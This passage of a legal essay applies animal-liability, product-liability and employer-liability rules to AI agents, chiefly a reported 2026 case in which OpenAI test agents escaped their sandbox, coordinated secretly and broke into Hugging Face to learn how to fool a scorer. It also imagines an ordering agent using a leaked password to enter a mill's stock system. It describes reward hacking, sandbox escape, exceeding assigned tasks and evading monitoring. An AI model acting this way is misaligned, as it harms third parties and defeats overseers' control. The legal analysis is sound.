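This works well when the user is a customer who could not have changed the agent's design, but badly when the user is also the operator. The operator of the agent that attacked a Matplotlib volunteer gave it wide freedom and did not review the attack before the agent published it. Yao would take that freedom into account and reduce the protection of users who knowingly accept such risks. Even so, a rule that frees users from liability when an agent strays furthest gives them a reason not to supervise it, as Kolt feared. The developer may also be hard to identify, since this operator switched between several companies'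 models.

Under the animal rules, nobody has to decide whether the animal was still doing its job. If a sheepdog abandons the flock and bites a walker, the shepherd's liability depends on what he knew about the dog and how carefully he kept it. This is an advantage in cases involving AI agents, because a stranger whose files have disappeared should not have to reconstruct an agent's reasoning to work out whom to sue. Yao's distinctions are more useful afterwards, when the operator and developer divide the cost between them.

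### What no animal does

AI agents differ from animals in ways that matter more than whether somebody built them. Some increase the keeper's responsibility, and others shift part of it to somebody else.

Unlike an animal, an AI agent can follow written instructions, including laws. This strengthens the operator's responsibility, because telling an agent not to enter other people's systems takes almost no effort. But the instruction should not excuse the operator if the agent disobeys it. An employer can be liable even for something he told his staff not to do, if they did it in the course of their work.

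Unlike a tiger, an AI agent may be able to copy itself, so an operator who lets an agent start copies on other machines has chosen a much larger risk. That choice increases the operator's responsibility, even though the operator has less control and may be unable to stop a copy once it is running on a stranger's server. Courts should judge the operator's care mainly by the decision to allow copying.

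When millions of copies of an AI agent share a flaw, responsibility should move towards the developer. Suppose a flaw causes £500 of damage in one out of every 10,000 installations. An operator with one installation can expect to cause 5 pence of harm, so it has little reason to look for the flaw. Across two million installations, the total is £100,000, spread over 200 victims. If the developer can repair the flaw for £20,000, making it pay for all 200 accidents gives it a good reason to do so. Product liability handles this better than the animal rules, which developed for harm done by individual animals.

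Agents can also hire people, which lets them do physical harm without a robot. If a courier delivers a package without knowing what is in it, the operator is as responsible as if the agent had delivered it itself. The operator is less responsible only if the person hired understood the plan and could have refused. Even then, the two should normally share liability, because the agent recruited that person.

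An operator has less liability in tort to someone who negotiated with its agent. The organisers in Davos chose to deal with Heyneman's agent and could have asked him to confirm the sponsorship, a chance that the victim of a break-in doesn't get. Contract law can determine whether the deal was binding, and Heyneman eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. People outside the negotiation need more protection. If two shops' agents agree to keep prices high, the shops' customers pay more even though they had no part in the agreement. Kolt adds that one company may supply the agents on both sides, which gives it a responsibility of its own.

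### Three models compared

The models also treat outside interference differently. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer owes no less when a third party's act combines with a defect to cause the damage. If an agent is defective because it obeys orders hidden in a web page, the manufacturer must pay in full even though a criminal planted them. The outcome under employer liability is less certain, because Lior accepts that hacking can add unexpected people to the possible principals. The operator could then argue that the hacker was in charge.

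Product liability is also the most helpful of the three when nobody knows who owns the agent, because a victim may be able to identify the product but not its user. If the victim cannot find a responsible business in the EU, he can ask the distributor to name one or its own supplier. A distributor that does neither within a month becomes liable itself.

The table assumes that the harm is of a kind each model covers.

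| Situation | Animal rules | Product liability under the EU directive | Employer liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defect | The keeper pays if the agent is wild or the keeper knew of the danger; otherwise the victim must prove negligence | The manufacturer pays, even if it was careful | The operator pays if a person who did the same thing would have committed a wrong |
| A departure from the task | The departure makes no difference to the keeper's liability | The manufacturer pays if the departure shows that the agent was defective | The operator pays if the agent was still trying to do its job, but may not if it had changed its goal |
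| Outside interference | The keeper usually pays in England; South African law excuses an owner if an outsider provoked the animal | The manufacturer pays in full if a defect contributed to the damage | Uncertain, because the outsider may count as the principal |
| An unknown owner | The last keeper is liable, but the victim has to find that person | The manufacturer, importer or distributor may pay, but non-commercial open-source software is exempt | The victim has no employer to sue, unless the developer counts as a second principal |

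## A worked case: the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is a good case for applying the animal rules in order because OpenAI built the agents, ran them and set their tasks, and both companies have published accounts of what happened.

### What happened

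OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and use software flaws. To see the models' full ability, it ran them without the safeguards in the versions its customers use. The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but the agents could fetch software packages through a service on OpenAI's network.

According to OpenAI's August technical report, the tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July, some of them began leaving each other messages inside the package service, although OpenAI meant them to work separately. Agents also used a previously unknown flaw in the service to reach the internet.

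There they found Hugging Face users' login credentials, which anyone could have found, and used them along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break in. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments to others.

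OpenAI's first statement, on 21 July, described an attempt to steal test solutions. After reading the agents' reasoning, METR instead concluded that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers the test required, but expected the scoring software to reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's version of the scorer never checked for cheating, so the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

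METR's evidence has limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards as out of scope. The investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did and why, but it provides little evidence about whether OpenAI was careful.

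### OpenAI as keeper

OpenAI was the agents' keeper because it owned the models, chose what the agents could reach, and could switch them off, as it began to do on 19 July.

The number of agents does not affect liability. A farmer with 700 cattle in a neighbour's field is the keeper of every one, and likewise Hugging Face would not have to show which agent did which damage. The use of two models does not affect liability either. An internal research model drove most of the attack, and Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity.

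Two other companies were involved but were not keepers. JFrog made the package service, so its role was like that of a company that supplies part of a fence. Modal, a cloud company, was hosting a customer's program that the agents took over and used as a base. Modal did not choose to keep the agents, just as a landowner does not choose to keep a fox that sleeps in his barn.

The remaining uncertainty is which OpenAI entity would pay. California has sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. Under the Animals Act, both could be keepers if one owned the models and the other ran them.

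### Wild or domestic

An American court would probably not class these agents as wild, because they attacked computers and not people.

The English definition, by contrast, suggests treating at least the research model like a dangerous species. Agents running on it took over parts of a working company's systems, which is strong evidence that it can do severe damage when unrestrained. It was also not in common use, since only a small number of OpenAI's staff had access to it.

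GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case. It has paying customers, so a court might treat it as commonly domesticated. One of its agents ran commands on a Hugging Face server, but it used a method that an agent on the research model had already used, so this is weaker evidence of what GPT-5.6 Sol could have done alone.

OpenAI could object that its customers never get agents like these. After the incident, it tested how often models attacked computer infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that ChatGPT's ordinary software and standing instructions could cut the rate more than 100-fold. Animal law would treat those safeguards as a cage and classify the animal as if it were uncaged. Standing instructions are more like a cage than like training, which makes the animal itself gentler, because OpenAI could remove them and did so for a test.

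### An animal kept in a laboratory

OpenAI (2026) stressed in its updates that it never intended to release the research model. The company was in the position of a laboratory that keeps a dangerous animal to study it.

English law exempts an approved laboratory from the licence that other keepers need, but not from strict liability. California had no comparable system for approving OpenAI's sandbox before a test began.

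Tests show which safeguards a model needs, and a developer that fears strict liability might run fewer of them and release models it understands less well. That is a reasonable argument for treating tests more leniently. But the developer would pay only when a test harmed someone who, like Hugging Face, had not agreed to take part, and it could usually reduce that risk by building a better sandbox or running fewer agents at once.

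Testing also makes it harder for a developer to claim it was surprised that a model could break into computers, since the developer set out to measure that ability.

### What OpenAI knew

If a court classed the agents as domestic, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI knew about their dangerous tendency. OpenAI's staff had at least three warnings before the attack:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed some forbidden internet access.
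- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to agents working on ExploitGym, which were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had crashed the service, responders found signs that an intruder had gained administrator control of it.

OpenAI took the service offline, closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again the next day.

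OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. That alone would not defeat the claim in England, because a keeper counts as knowing what an employee in charge of the animal knew. The parties would argue over who was in charge of the agents. The on-call security staff were in charge of the network but perhaps not the agents. The researchers running the test were clearly in charge of the agents, so a court would ask what their colleagues had told them.

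OpenAI could also argue that it had no warning of this harm, because its staff had seen agents break into its own systems but never into another company's. Under the Mishnah's rule, a warning covers only the kind of harm the animal has already done. But breaking into another company's systems is the same kind of harm as breaking into OpenAI's. An owner whose ox has gored his own cattle has been warned that it may gore his neighbour's.

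The agents' behaviour also fits the English rule, from the case of the bolting horses, that a dangerous characteristic may appear only in particular circumstances. Ninety-three percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved. The longer OpenAI let agents work, the more likely they were to join the board. OpenAI calculated these figures afterwards, so they are better evidence that the agents had the characteristic than that anyone knew about it in July.

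American law would help Hugging Face less, because it requires a tendency that is abnormal for the animal's category. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. Anthropic's four incidents of unauthorised access also suggest that such behaviour is common. If agents from most developers behave this way under test, the behaviour is not abnormal, and Hugging Face would have to rely on negligence.

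### The kind of harm

The break-in is a clear example of an AI agent's characteristic danger, because the agents tried to advance their task by taking a harmful step that nobody had asked for. OpenAI had asked them to hack only the software in the test. METR found that agents joined the attack even after recognising that it was outside their assignment.

The type of loss is a bigger obstacle. Hugging Face said that the agents accessed five customer datasets and that the intrusion affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Its main losses were therefore probably the cost of investigating, replacing credentials and repairing servers. Hugging Face is in much the same position as the farmers near Pirbright who lost money but still had their cattle. The existing animal rules would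 probably give it little or no compensation, whichever class the agents belonged to.

A statute that covered the cost of restoring data and investigating an agent's actions would compensate for most of this loss. It would not compensate for all of it, because the agents copied private code and data without deleting the originals. The owners have nothing to restore, but their secrets may be worth less. A legislature should add the cost of replacing exposed credentials and warning the people affected, since both are easy to measure. It could leave the lost value of the secrets to the law on trade secrets and personal data.

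### OpenAI's possible excuses

OpenAI would have few good excuses under the animal rules. It could point to the flaws in Hugging Face's systems, but a company is not careless just because it failed to fix a flaw nobody knew about. The users who left credentials in public view were more at fault. If they claimed for their own losses, a court could reduce their damages, but their carelessness should not count against Hugging Face.

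Blaming JFrog would not help against a strict liability claim either. A keeper whose tiger gets out through a faulty lock has to compensate the victim first and can then seek to recover the money from the locksmith.

OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because running code on Hugging Face's systems seemed unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". In South Africa, a dog owner may have a defence if an outsider provoked the dog. But the agent that posted "GO" was also OpenAI's, so OpenAI has no better a defence than an owner whose dog was provoked by another of the owner's dogs.

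Some agents refused to join in, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Their restraint would not protect OpenAI from liability, just as one elephant's good temper did not protect the circus.

### Care before and after the escape

OpenAI's best argument on negligence is that it had repaired the weaknesses it knew about. The agents got out on 8 July through a different flaw, unknown even to the software's maker. A dog owner who fills in the hole under his fence acts sensibly, but he now knows that the dog digs, so he may still be careless if he puts it straight back in the garden with nobody watching.

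The lack of supervision is therefore the strongest evidence against OpenAI. The company already used software to monitor models' reasoning in many of its training runs, but not in these tests. It later estimated that the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had improved the system by then, so the estimate benefits from hindsight. Even so, a court could ask why a test with the safeguards off had less monitoring than ordinary training.

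The two sides differ about how OpenAI found out. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claimed that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face.

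Even by OpenAI's account, six days passed between the end of the attack and the alarm that exposed it. Under a rule like Ohio's old one for escaped animals, the reporting period would start when the keeper should have discovered the escape. Given the alert on 27 June, that could be well before 19 July.

Recapture was also slow. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model found keys the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control of the package service. OpenAI reported shutting down the research model's family by 23 July, but found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

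OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule and now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Other developers that test such models will find it harder to defend a looser rule after the next escape, especially because OpenAI called this escape a "warning shot" for the world.

### Three classifications compared

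The choice of class would change what Hugging Face had to prove more than it would change how much it recovered.

| Class | What Hugging Face would have to prove | Most important fact | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild | That OpenAI kept the agents and the harm came from their characteristic danger | The research model's ability to take over a real company's servers | Whether the American definition can cover agents that do not injure people |
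| Domestic | Also that OpenAI knew of the tendency; otherwise, negligence | The warnings in May, June and July | Who at OpenAI knew, and whether the tendency was abnormal |
| Straying livestock | That the agents got past an access control and caused a loss | The use of other people's credentials to enter private systems | Whether credentials left in public view amount to an open gate |

Hugging Face would find the livestock rule the easiest to use, because it could prove the entry from its own records. The open-gate argument is weak, because the agents went much further into the systems than the exposed credentials allowed.

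Without a wider definition of damage, though, winning the argument about whether OpenAI's agents resemble tigers, dogs or cattle would be worth very little.

### California's suit

California took a different approach when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 under two state laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares.

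The comparison with animals appears neither in the complaint's introduction nor in OpenAI's response to the suit. Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In animal law, this would be an argument about knowledge and care, and it would work even if the agents were classed as domestic animals.

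OpenAI's own account partly supports Bonta's argument, because OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. Hugging Face's first announcement, quoted by Cyber Daily, adds a little support by describing the attack as matching a scenario "the industry has been forecasting". But that forecast shows that people expected attacks by AI agents in general. It does not show that OpenAI should have expected its own sandbox to fail.

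Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but it had publicly disclosed 27. An animal keeper's liability does not normally depend on what he told other people about the animal, so this part of the case has no close equivalent in the animal rules.

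OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked with the Attorney General's office. Bonta disputes that OpenAI worked with his office and accuses it of obstructing his investigation.

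Pusateri's first argument could help OpenAI under the American rule for domestic animals, where a tendency common to the whole category does not make the owner strictly liable. But it is risky in a case about foreseeability, because OpenAI could have expected a danger that every laboratory has identified.

The state wants court orders to end the alleged unlawful practices and the nuisance, the surrender of profits from them, the return of money OpenAI improperly obtained, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be much larger if the court counted each misleading statement or misled customer.

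The orders are therefore likely to matter more than the penalties. They could change how OpenAI tests its models before anyone else is hurt, which makes them more like a council's power to regulate a tiger's cage than a mauling victim's claim for damages. However, the suit does not seek compensation for Hugging Face's losses. Hugging Face has been on good terms with OpenAI since the attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, publicly thanked OpenAI for collaborating, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had contributed to Hugging Face's 23-page account of the incident.

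### A bakery and its flour mill

OpenAI was the developer, operator and user, so the only question was what it was liable for. When different businesses hold those roles, the same tests also determine which business is liable.

Suppose a bakery with six employees subscribes to an agent that orders its ingredients. A software company built the agent and runs its model. The bakery connects the agent to its email and to its account with a flour mill. One week the mill runs out of rye flour. The agent finds a password that someone at the mill once emailed to the bakery by mistake, enters the mill's stock system and reassigns another customer's flour to the bakery. The mill spends £6,000 investigating and correcting its records, and loses £9,000 in income from the other customer.

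The bakery is a keeper because it decided what the agent could access and can disconnect it. The software company is arguably a second keeper while the model runs on its servers. The agent probably belongs to the domestic class, since using a password found in an email takes far less ability than breaking into Hugging Face.

Under the ordinary rule for domestic animals, the bakery would probably owe nothing. It had no warning that the agent misused passwords, and connecting an ordering agent to email is not obviously careless. The software company would be strictly liable for the harm if other customers had complained to it about the same behaviour and the law covered financial loss.

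Under the livestock rule, the bakery would have to pay because the agent entered the stock system, however careful the bakery had been. That seems harsh on a small business, but the mill had even less control over the agent. Because the mill sent out its own password, a court might reduce its £15,000 claim by a fifth, to £12,000.

The mill should be able to collect that sum from either keeper. This matters if the bakery has little money or its insurance excludes AI. The mill's contract with the bakery might forbid customers from entering the stock system, an advantage that Hugging Face may lack.

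The software company should normally bear the final cost. It can test the model, compare reports from all its customers and change the safeguards. OpenAI's experiments suggest that safeguards can make a very large difference. The bakery can do little beyond limiting the agent's access and switching it off when something goes wrong. But the bakery should bear a share if the software company had clearly warned it not to connect a mailbox containing passwords, or if the bakery left the agent running after the mill phoned.
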